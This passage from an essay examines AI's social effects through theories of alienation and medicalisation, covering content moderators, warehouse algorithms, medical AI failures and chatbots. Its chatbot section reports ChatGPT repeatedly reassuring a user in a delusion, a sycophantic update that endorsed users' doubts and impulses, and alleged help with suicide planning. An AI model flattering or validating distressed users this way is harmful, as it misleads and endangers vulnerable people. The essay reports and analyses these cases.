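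### Alienation without a human essence

Marx's account rests on a claim about human essence that many people reject. Someone who wants an undemanding job and long evenings with her children may not believe that free production is her essence. In *Alienation*, Jaeggi (2014) tries to do without a fixed essence. She argues that people are alienated when they fail to appropriate their actions, roles and desires, meaning to make them their own. They may feel powerless over their lives, be unable to identify with their role, experience some of their own desires as foreign, or become indifferent to what they used to care about. A Sama moderator quoted by Odongo describes something close to Jaeggi's idea of powerlessness when he calls himself "just a machine doing tasks every 50 seconds".

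This definition is easier to apply to a workplace than Marx's, since a critic only has to establish whether people can control what they do and recognise it as theirs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that Jaeggi's examples place both the problem and the remedy in a person's thoughts and dispositions. If so, a course in positive thinking might cure alienation without any change to the quota. Marx would have looked for the remedy in who owns and runs the firm.

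Both versions of alienation are distinct from exploitation, which concerns how people divide the value of work. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of labelling. By Perrigo's account, the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of it, when the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist was $1.52. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 and that its fee also covered premises, benefits and supervisors. If Sama had passed on the entire $12.50, the charge of exploitation would have been much weaker, but the labellers would still have been reading the same passages under the same quota. Low pay can also occur without alienation, as when a poet earns almost nothing from work that is entirely her own.

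Alienation differs from unemployment, which takes the work away altogether and can be worse than doing it on bad terms. It also differs from job dissatisfaction, a feeling that may come from a long commute or a rude colleague. Philosophers describe people who feel estranged as subjectively alienated, but they also recognise an objective kind of alienation, in which circumstances stop someone from developing her abilities, even if she is cheerful at work.

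### Trauma and the Kenyan courts

The medical evidence from Sama concerns its Facebook moderators, who looked at images and videos, not the people who labelled text for OpenAI. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. Their lawyers filed the diagnoses in court on 4 December 2024, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). Odongo, who read the court records, reports that 81% of those evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms that lasted at least a year after they left. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. Managers first allowed them 70 seconds per item and later cut this to 50.

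The 81% figure can't be generalised to all moderators, because people who join a lawsuit are more likely to be ill than people who don't. The diagnoses also come from one side of an unfinished case. But the harm isn't limited to Kenya. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle similar claims by moderators in the United States.

Trauma also differs from alienation. A war surgeon may develop PTSD from work that she chose, directs and believes in. The moderators' case involves both, because they had so little control over their exposure. A moderator who must make a decision every 50 seconds can't look away for long, and software or a supervisor will notice if she does.

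Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because Sama employed the moderators. Musambi (2024), in *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*, reported that Meta lost an appeal on that point in September 2024. DW's *Africa's content moderators want compensation for job trauma* mentions mediation after the ruling. Reports disagree widely on how much the 185 moderators in that case want. Musambi gives $1.6 billion, while the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* gives 25.9 billion shillings, about $200 million. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

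In February 2026 other Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers what they saw while labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that the footage showed people having sex, undressing and handling bank details, and regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations. Less than two months later Meta ended its contract with Sama. Sama tried unsuccessfully to keep the work, and on 16 April it gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama denies, and a Kenyan workers' organisation believes that Meta was punishing the staff for speaking out. The timing is consistent with the workers' suspicion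 but doesn't prove it.

In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human-rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports its complaint that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their labour does not get involved. Exploitation and alienation have a common cause here, because the firm that decides what the work is for has no employment contract with the people who do it.

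### Deskilling and algorithmic management

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) remains the main account of how employers take control of the activity of work. Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued that managers separate conception (planning a job) from execution (carrying it out). A craftsman does both, and because he knows more about the job than his employer does, he is hard to hurry or replace. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", advised employers to study the craft, gather its knowledge in a planning office and give workers exact instructions for small tasks. The employer can then hire cheaper workers for most tasks and tell at once when someone is slow. Braverman called the result the degradation of work, and later writers usually call it deskilling.

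Braverman's thesis failed as a general law, because new technology created skilled occupations as well as destroying them, and some employers got better work by leaving people alone. Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who took a job as a machine operator in a Chicago factory, argued in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) that his fellow workers had turned the quota into a game and often enjoyed beating it. But Braverman accurately described one method of control, which software has since made cheaper.

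Algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, assess and discipline workers, begins with measurement. In an Amazon warehouse, a handheld scanner records each item a worker picks up or puts away, and when. France's data-protection authority fined the company's French warehouse arm €32 million in December 2023 and objected to three of the measures taken from these scanners: items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, scanners idle for ten minutes or more, and pauses in work of between one and ten minutes. Amazon rejected the findings and said that warehouses need such systems for safety and quality.

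The software then compares these measurements with a target, such as a number of items per hour, and penalises workers who fall short. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors, though a supervisor could override them. One Baltimore warehouse had fired about 300 people for inefficiency in little more than a year. Scanners allow a company to monitor every worker all the time, whereas a foreman with a stopwatch could monitor only a few people for part of the day. Workers also can't explain to a scanner that something outside their control, such as a blocked aisle, slowed them down.

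The effects on health are disputed. In December 2024 the staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. They also obtained an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, which linked faster work to more injuries and recommended easing discipline over work speed. Amazon did not adopt the recommendation. It replied that the study's analysis was faulty, that the committee had relied on old documents and that its injury rate had fallen by 28% since 2019. Comparing Amazon with other warehouses can't separate the effects of its software from those of the goods, robots or shift lengths, so the internal study is better evidence that pace matters, though Amazon contests it most directly. High turnover also suggests that the work harms employees. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon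 was losing about 150% of its hourly workers a year, equivalent to replacing all of them every eight months.

Platform companies, which hand out jobs through an app, have gone further in automating the penalty. Deliveroo's software in Italy used to lower a rider's ranking for missing a booked session, which gave the rider a later and poorer choice of shifts. In December 2020 a court in Bologna held this discriminatory because the software treated riders who were ill or on strike the same as those who missed a session without good reason. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud, and found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. The European Union has since required that a human make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into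 national law. The rule will help only if that person has the time and authority to disagree with the software.

### Office workers and the length of the day

Office workers seldom have quotas measured in seconds, and many chose their own AI tools. Research on these workers has focused on hours and pay, which are easier to measure than control over work, and the results conflict.

Jiang, Park, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which Americans recorded how they spent a day. People in occupations more exposed to AI came to work longer and have less leisure. Being in the more exposed quarter of the workforce rather than the less exposed quarter was associated with about 2.2 extra hours of work a week, and the gap widened after the release of ChatGPT. The effect was stronger where AI made monitoring easier and where workers had little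 bargaining power, so that customers and firms captured most of the gain. The study measures whether AI could do an occupation's tasks, not whether the diarist used it. Another change in the same occupations, such as the spread of home working, could explain part of the result.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers on their actual use of chatbots and linked the answers to official registers of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, accounting and software development. Chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time and spending most of the saved time on other work.

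These two findings can both be true. Registers record the hours that employers report, so if an accountant answers messages at ten in the evening without extra pay, that time won't appear in the register, but she would enter it in a diary. Danish workers also have strong unions, and Jiang and colleagues found the smallest effects where workers could bargain. Still, neither study settles what causes what, which a randomised experiment can test better. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave an AI assistant to a random selection of some 7,000 office workers at 66 firms. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside normal hours.

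The experiment lasted six months, and the employers had not reorganised anybody's job around the tool. Over a longer period, more work may fill the time saved. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, followed a technology company of about 200 people for eight months and found employees working faster, taking on tasks that used to belong to colleagues and writing prompts during lunch or late in the evening. One company can't represent the economy, and people sometimes work long hours out of enthusiasm. But many of these employees later felt stretched, without ever having decided to work more. Jaeggi's account of alienation would apply here, even though managers had not imposed the extra work.

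### Work that consists of a relationship

Marx was thinking of factories, which make physical goods, but in nursing, teaching and therapy the relationship is a large part of the product. The sociologist Allison Pugh spent about five years interviewing and observing people in such jobs, and in *The Last Human Job* (2024) she calls their work "connective labour". A good therapist or teacher understands what another person is feeling and reflects it back, so that the person feels seen. Pugh argues that employers are making this work harder by imposing scripts, checklists and data entry, which leave practitioners little time to respond to the people they serve. Even hospital chaplains have to log their visits. Automating a job seems like a smaller change once it has become this limited and scripted.

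For the practitioner this is alienation in a fairly strict sense, because she loses both control of the activity and the relationship that gave it a point. The concept applies less readily to patients, who aren't at work. Members of the public in a 2025 study of views on medical AI spoke of isolation, which can fit the broader definition of alienation as a separation between people who belong together. But their worry is weaker evidence than a record of patients seeing less of their doctors would be. What the machine replaces also matters. Pugh is suspicious of the argument that an automated therapist is better than nothing, because people who make it treat the shortage of human therapists as unavoidable. The argument still has some force for a person who has nobody to talk to tonight. Software that writes up a doctor's notes could also undo some of the damage Pugh describes, if the hospital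 doesn't use the time saved to book more patients.

### The contented worker and the problem of proof

Suppose an insurance clerk has an AI tool that drafts routine letters. She hated writing them, now spends her mornings on complicated claims, and likes the tool. On Marx's account she is still alienated, because her employer owns the letters and directs her work, but that was equally true before she had the tool. Herbert Marcuse, a twentieth-century Marxist philosopher, would have distrusted her contentment, since he thought people in rich societies had learned to find satisfaction in alienated lives. People can be wrong about their own interests, but this argument is dangerous to rely on because a critic who discounts every happy worker's testimony can learn nothing from workers.

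Jaeggi's account gives a more useful answer. The clerk has gained control and is less alienated than before if she decides when to use the tool, can overrule it and has a say in what she does with the mornings. She has lost control if her manager doubles the number of claims and she approves drafts she has no time to read. The fact that she likes the tool in its first month doesn't show which will happen.

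There is good evidence for the happier outcome in at least one workplace. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, beginners made most of the gains, and new staff were less likely to leave. Agents who had used the system still did better during outages, so they seem to have learned from it, contrary to what Braverman would have predicted. Other tools may have had the effect he feared. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and other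 changes at the centres might explain some of the drop.

A harder objection is that nothing could count against a charge of alienation. If unhappy workers are alienated, and happy ones are alienated without knowing it, then the charge fits any workplace. This objection succeeds against the objective version in its broadest form, because no survey or experiment could show whether selling one's labour separates a person from her essence.

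Critics can reply with a narrower claim about discretion, which outsiders can observe. A researcher can establish who sets the order and pace of tasks, whether a worker may stop without giving a reason, how often she overrules the software and what happens to her when she does. Surveys have asked similar questions for decades. In Britain the share of workers with a lot of influence over their tasks fell from about six in ten in 1992 to about one in three in 2024, though AI can't have caused a decline that began in the 1990s. Discretion also has consequences that don't depend on a theory of human nature. A long-running study of some 10,000 British civil servants found more heart disease among those with little control over their work, after allowing for the usual risk factors.

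A claim of this kind can turn out false. If staff keep or gain control over their work after a firm introduces an AI system, the system has not alienated them in this sense. But the narrower claim leaves out the fact that people sometimes lose discretion for good reasons. Airline pilots have to follow checklists, and few feel estranged from flying because of it. They know what the checklists are for, their profession helped write them, and they may depart from them in an emergency. The moderator with 50 seconds per video has no comparable say over her quota.

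## Medicalisation and harm to patients

When Facebook's former moderators took their diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder to court in Nairobi, a complaint about working conditions became one about illness. Employers and unions can argue over a working condition such as a quota of one decision every 50 seconds. Treating the harm as an illness means that a doctor can diagnose it and a judge can award compensation. Sociologists call such a change medicalisation, whether or not it helps the moderators.

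### Four accounts of medicalisation

The American sociologist Irving Zola (1972), in *The Medicalizing of Society*, argued that medicine was taking over from religion and law as the institution that tells people how to live. A priest might once have called heavy drinking a sin, and a magistrate an offence. A doctor calls it unhealthy, which seems to pass no moral judgement, but Zola thought this appearance misleading. He attributed the change to people's reliance on experts in a complicated technological society, rather than to ambitious doctors. People often relied on experts reluctantly, and in doing so gave doctors an authority that they had not always sought.

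Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic, was much harsher. In *Medical Nemesis* (1976) he used "social iatrogenesis" to mean damage to health from the way a society organises medicine, rather than from a particular drug or operation. He argued that a diagnosis often turns a political complaint, for example about exhausting work, into a demand for treatment, so the work doesn't change. Illich's hostility to medicine led him to make some factual errors. He wrote that the life expectancy of adult American men had begun to fall and would probably fall further, but it rose for most of the next four decades, partly because doctors got better at treating heart disease. His argument about political complaints doesn't depend on that forecast.

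In *Medicalization and Social Control*, Peter Conrad (1992) describes medicalisation as defining a problem in medical terms, which can happen on three levels. On the conceptual level, people use medical words for a problem, perhaps with no doctor involved. On the institutional level, an organisation adopts a medical approach, and doctors may decide who qualifies for help while other staff do the daily work. On the interactional level, a doctor diagnoses or treats someone, for instance by prescribing tranquillisers to a patient with an unhappy family life. Medicalisation also comes in degrees and can be reversed, as when the American Psychiatric Association voted in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as an illness. Conrad's definition does not require a doctor, so it can also apply to an app.

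Clarke, Shim and colleagues (2003), in *Biomedicalization*, argued that medicalisation had changed since about 1985. Medicine had begun to deal with health as well as illness, and people had acquired a moral duty to stay well by monitoring themselves and treating their risks. Computerised records also let organisations sort patients into risk groups, which created a new kind of person, who is "high-risk" without being ill. Clarke and her colleagues apply the term "biomedicalisation" to many developments, from genetics and cosmetic injections to the growth of a commercial health sector. This breadth makes the concept better suited to describing a period than to deciding whether a given AI system medicalises anything, for which Conrad's definition is more useful.

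### Ordinary medicine, overdiagnosis and bias

Much medical AI does not medicalise anything new. Software used to find tumours on mammograms takes over part of a radiologist's job, but breast cancer was a medical problem long before the software existed.

Overdiagnosis can be mistaken for medicalisation because both produce more patients. van Dijk, Faber and colleagues (2016), in *Medicalisation and Overdiagnosis*, explain that overdiagnosis happens within medicine, when a test finds a real abnormality that would never have caused symptoms or death, whereas medicalisation extends medicine to something new. Overdiagnosis is by definition a mistake, but medicalisation can be a great benefit. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, points out that doctors can't identify overdiagnosis in an individual patient. If a man takes blood thinners and never has a stroke, nobody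 can tell whether the drug prevented one or he was never going to have one. Only a comparison between groups can show that some of the treatment was unnecessary.

Bias in care is a separate problem, in which everyone agrees that a patient is ill but she gets worse treatment than other people with the same illness because of her race, sex or income.

### How a healthy person becomes someone to monitor

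Sensor data from phones and watches can lead to a diagnosis. A phone can record how far its owner travels, how often she calls people and how late she looks at the screen, and a watch can add her pulse and sleep. Researchers call this digital phenotyping, which *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression* defines as the moment-by-moment measurement of behaviour and physiology through personal devices. A model then compares her readings with a norm, which may be based on other people's data or her own past data. If her readings differ from the norm, the software labels the difference as a risk, for example of depression. It may then advise her to fill in a questionnaire, see a doctor or keep monitoring herself.

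She does not have to feel ill at any point in this sequence. If she has stayed at home for a month because her father died, the sensors will record much the same pattern as they would for a depressive episode. Grief then becomes a possible symptom, which is what Conrad means by medicalisation at the conceptual level, even if she ignores the advice.

In *Individuals on alert*, Samerski (2018) studies how such warnings affect people. She builds on the sociologist David Armstrong, who in 1995 described a "surveillance medicine" that looks for risk factors in the healthy as well as symptoms in the sick. She argues that people use phones and watches to carry out this surveillance on themselves, and that they misunderstand the results by taking a probability that describes a group as a fact about their own bodies. Samerski quotes a genetic counsellor who told a healthy woman that a mutation would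 give her an 80 to 85% lifetime risk of breast cancer. The counsellor said that the statistic "says nothing at a personal level", then called the risk very high and advised her to be careful.

The counsellor did contradict herself, but Samerski's argument goes too far. A householder has good reason to buy insurance even though she doesn't know whether her house will burn down, and an 80% risk of cancer is likewise a good reason for regular scans. The argument is much more persuasive about the weak correlations that a phone picks up, where an alert may cause weeks of worry over a small change in the odds. Samerski's interviews and recordings come from genetic counselling, so her claims about health apps are predictions.

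Research on mood tracking has mostly concerned people who were already ill. Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025) reviewed such research in *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*. They searched nearly 13,000 records for studies that had followed diagnosed patients for at least 12 weeks, and found nine. Four of these reported accuracies, which ranged from 81% to 91%. A tool that warns someone with recurrent depression of a relapse might spare her months of misery, and it does not medicalise her condition, which is already a medical one.

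The same tool would do worse in the general population. Suppose that 50 people out of 1,000 are depressed, and that a model flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 45 people who are depressed and 95 who are not. The same base-rate effect makes police face searches produce so many innocent suspects. The harm depends largely on who receives the alert, because a doctor could reassure most of the 95 after a short conversation, while an employer might not talk to them at all.

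Companies also have a commercial reason to send alerts. In *Surveillance Capitalism + the Medical Gaze = Yikes*, the bioethicist Adam Omelianchuk describes an app that graded his snoring, mostly as "epic". He didn't know how to interpret the score, but it made him worry that he should see a specialist. He fears that firms will combine the business model Zuboff describes with medical authority and profit from making healthy people feel unwell. His experience alone is weak evidence for that, though drug advertising has worked in a similar way for decades.

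### Smartwatches and irregular heartbeats

The evidence for heart alerts from watches is better. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots and strokes, and several watches now warn wearers who may have it without knowing. *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence* (Green, Haase and Spalletta, 2025) draws on interviews with 43 Danish general practitioners. The doctors valued data from patients with a known illness but were much less happy when healthy people arrived with an alert, which one doctor called the result of "unauthorized screening". Doctors can't base a diagnosis on the watch, so they have to order more tests. If these confirm the condition, guidelines have recommended offering blood thinners, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

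The Danish LOOP trial tested whether looking harder for atrial fibrillation helps prevent strokes. It enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had other risk factors for stroke, and gave some of them an implanted heart monitor. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 32% of the monitored group and about 12% of the others, and so treated a far larger share of the monitored group. Strokes and similar clots occurred in 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Green and her co-authors take this as a sign that much of the extra detection was overdiagnosis. That reading is reasonable, but the trial can't rule out a modest benefit.

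Manufacturers have tested whether their devices' alerts are accurate, which is easier than testing whether the alerts help patients. The Apple Heart Study tested the accuracy of the watch's alerts in 419,297 people, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether getting an alert left anyone better off. Green and colleagues object that companies sell the product first and leave public health systems to find out, at public expense, whether it works.

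Most of this is not medicalisation on Conrad's definition, because atrial fibrillation was already a disease. He proposed a separate word, "healthicization", for advice to exercise or eat less fat to avoid a known disease, because such advice turns health into a moral matter rather than turning a moral matter into a medical one. But the monitors have also led to a new category, "subclinical atrial fibrillation", for people whose irregular heartbeat only a device would have detected. Clarke's account fits these people well, since they feel healthy but now have a risk to manage.

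Hospital research can also extend monitoring, even when it starts with people who are already ill. In *Towards responsible surveillance in preventive health data-AI research*, Muller, van Delden and van Thiel (2025) examined Hypermarker, a European project that uses AI to choose blood-pressure drugs for individual patients. They worry that the linked data on diet, genes and habits could later be used for other purposes, including some outside health care. The project has safeguards against this, including methods that analyse data without pooling them in one place.

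### The parts of medicine that a computer can handle

Developers can automate only what they can turn into data. Emah and Bennett (2025) argue in *Algorithmic emergence?* that this gradually changes medicine. Developers choose the areas that suit computation, and hospitals then build records and equipment to supply the data. Those areas come to look the most important, while whatever a patient can only describe in words counts for less. *From Asking "What" to "Says Who"* (2025), a preprint, makes a similar case and names radiology, dermatology and cardiology as the favoured specialties.

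Emah and Bennett trace the habit to evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing treatment on the best available research, which in Britain has come to mean mainly trials and statistics. Their example is the body mass index, a simple ratio of weight to height that helped establish obesity as an epidemic by making it easy to count. They expect AI to strengthen this tendency and to present findings about groups as if they were personal advice.

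Emah and Bennett's paper is a conceptual analysis, so it can't show how far any of this has gone. AI may have flourished in radiology simply because hospitals had millions of digital images with doctors' reports attached. Language models also work with ordinary prose, including a patient's own account of her pain, which weakens the claim that AI must neglect what people say. Emah and Bennett think medicine ranks randomised trials too highly, but critics who want to restrain medical technology need trials at least as much as its makers do, since it took one to cast doubt on the benefits of monitoring healthy hearts.

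Still, their central point about convenient data accounts very well for the most famous failure of a medical algorithm.

### Patients who went without care

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra help, such as visits from specialised nurses. They had records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection,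 Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Selecting patients by health would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study shows which patients missed out on selection, but not how many became sicker as a result. In response to the findings, the researchers soon worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted illness, which cut the measured bias by 84%, and regulators in New York demanded an explanation from UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software. In 2024 the federal government required hospitals and insurers that receive federal funding to look for discrimination in such tools and reduce it. It is unclear how many hospitals replaced the old version.

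The second case is about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use, sold them a model that was meant to warn of it early. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight patients with an alarm had the condition. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, and guessing would give 50%.

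Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. A second Michigan team, Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), found that the original model's predictions were barely better than chance when the team excluded everything recorded after a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model's apparent success therefore probably depended on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan studies don't count deaths, and doctors caught many of the cases that the software missed. In at least one emergency department, a randomised project found that acting on the alerts got antibiotics to patients sooner.

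The third dispute is still in court. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares an elderly patient with millions of earlier ones and estimates how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these estimates to overrule doctors and stop paying for care. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family says the insurer stopped covering his therapy after 19 days and that they paid for about a year of care themselves. The news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted.

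The lawsuit also alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals. That figure can't be the error rate for all refusals, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. A US Senate subcommittee published firmer figures in October 2024, which showed that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating its reviews. The company says the tool guides staff and families and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families proceed with their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that doctors and other clinical staff would make the decisions.

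Since 2024, federal rules have required private Medicare insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and have barred them from refusing care based on an algorithm alone. In January 2026 the government nevertheless began its own pilot in six states. Contractors use AI to review certain procedures in advance and earn a share of the savings, though a clinician must confirm every refusal.

Medicalisation explains none of these failures, since nobody turned a non-medical problem into a medical one. The patients were ill and did not get care. The first case is one of bias in care, which came about through what Lyon calls social sorting. The maker of the sepsis model had not tested its product well enough, and no social theory is needed to explain that. In the dispute over nH Predict, the families describe rationing by a company that keeps any money it does not spend. If STAT's report is right,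 naviHealth's staff also lost the discretion that a nurse or therapist would expect.

Medicalisation helps explain why an insurer's estimate has so much power. A man of 91 with a broken leg needs help washing and dressing, whether or not that need is called medical. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only while he has a medical need for skilled care, so whoever defines medical need controls the money. *Medical Nemesis* describes this authority in the hands of doctors, including their power to refuse to recognise a person's pain or disability. By his family's account, the insurer took that power away from Lokken's doctors.

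### Chatbots and mental distress

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. The New York Times, which reviewed the whole conversation, reported that he had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it had reassured him each time. Another chatbot then told him the discovery was almost certainly not real. Other cases have ended in death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT helped him plan it and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI responds that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got round its safeguards.

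In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

The numbers are alarming, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide each year, so many people in that state will write to any service with hundreds of millions of users. Some of them may be safer because they wrote to a chatbot that urged them to call someone. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot over months, which they can't do with the company's weekly percentages.

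There is better evidence that design affects how a chatbot treats someone in distress. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The company had given more weight to users' approval of individual answers, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In October it tested two versions of a later model on the same set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. By its own automated grading, the older version responded acceptably in 27% of them and the newer one in 92%, a difference that came from the product because the conversations were the same.

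Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

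### Whom "AI psychosis" blames

Journalists and users began to call such episodes "AI psychosis" in 2025, though it is not an official diagnosis. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. Most of the reported cases involve delusions, but fewer involve the hallucinations or disordered speech that psychiatrists also look for.

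The term is medical, and a critic could say that it attributes a fault in the product to the user's mind. Conrad warns that medical language makes a collective problem look like an individual one and shifts responsibility for it. If the problem is that some users are psychotic, the obvious remedy is to detect them and refer them to a doctor, and a chatbot that agrees with everybody can stay on the market. OpenAI's estimates are open to this criticism because they measure how many users show symptoms. Counting the conversations in which ChatGPT had endorsed a delusion would have directed attention to the company.

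But a medical label can also attribute suffering to something outside the patient. Conrad gives the example of post-traumatic stress disorder, which a small group of Vietnam veterans worked with psychiatrists to have recognised. The diagnosis attributed their suffering to the war rather than to their personal histories. Similarly, "asbestosis" names the mineral that damages the lungs and does not imply that the miner was at fault. "AI psychosis" also names a cause, which may help a plaintiff who has to prove an injury.

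The label therefore doesn't determine who is to blame, but it may be a poor description. Brooks seems to have recovered after getting a second opinion from another chatbot, and psychosis doesn't usually end that way. It would be more accurate to say that a persuasive product misled him. A woman with bipolar disorder whose chatbot encourages her through a manic episode does need a doctor, and calling her illness a design flaw would not help her. The company may also share responsibility in her case, because a product offered to the public should be safe for people who are not in perfect mental health.

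### When a diagnosis helps

Suppose a call-centre worker has slept badly for months, has stopped seeing friends and thinks of herself as lazy. Her watch keeps showing poor sleep, so she goes to a doctor, who diagnoses depression. She gets therapy and sick pay, and she stops blaming herself. This is medicalisation, because what she had taken for a moral failing is now treated as a medical problem, and she is much better off for it.

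Conrad would not dispute the example, because he acknowledges that medicalisation has benefits. Kaczmarek (2018), in *How to distinguish medicalization from over-medicalization?*, argues that medicalisation is not objectionable in itself and that each case should be judged by whether the problem is rightly understood as medical. Childbirth shows why this judgement matters. Van Dijk and colleagues note that medical care has made it far less deadly for mothers and babies, though caesarean rates in many countries have since risen well beyond the level that saves lives.

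Illich would have asked why the woman was sleeping badly. If the call centre changes her shifts every week, therapy may help her cope while the same rota makes a colleague ill. This is a serious objection when treatment replaces changing the rota, but treatment doesn't have to replace it. Doctors who treated smokers also campaigned for tougher rules on tobacco, and a dozen diagnoses from one call centre would give a union evidence to take to management.

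The Nairobi moderators have used their diagnoses in this way, as evidence against the companies that set the work. But this makes their claim depend on being ill. A moderator who watched the same videos under the same quota and came away miserable, but without a disorder that a psychiatrist would recognise, has much less evidence to show a judge.

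## The techno-optimist case

A list of wrongful arrests, punishing quotas and biased hospital software leaves out what AI prevents or makes possible, so it can't settle whether AI does more harm than good. Techno-optimists believe that these benefits far outweigh the harms, and that anyone who slows AI down is partly responsible for the benefits lost. Marc Andreessen, whose venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, gave the best-known version of this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder".

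The manifesto consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe", and it offers a list of "patron saints" in place of references. It does contain an argument, though, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Technological progress has been the main source of rising human welfare.
2. AI is a technology of this kind, and its effects will be larger.
3. Delaying AI therefore costs lives and income.
4. People can correct AI's harms as they appear, and the damage done before then is smaller than the cost of delay.
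5. So nobody should slow the development of AI.

Andreessen doesn't explicitly state the second half of step 4, but his conclusion depends on it. Waiting would be better if a fault did more damage before anyone corrected it than a delay would have done.

### How Andreessen and Amodei differ

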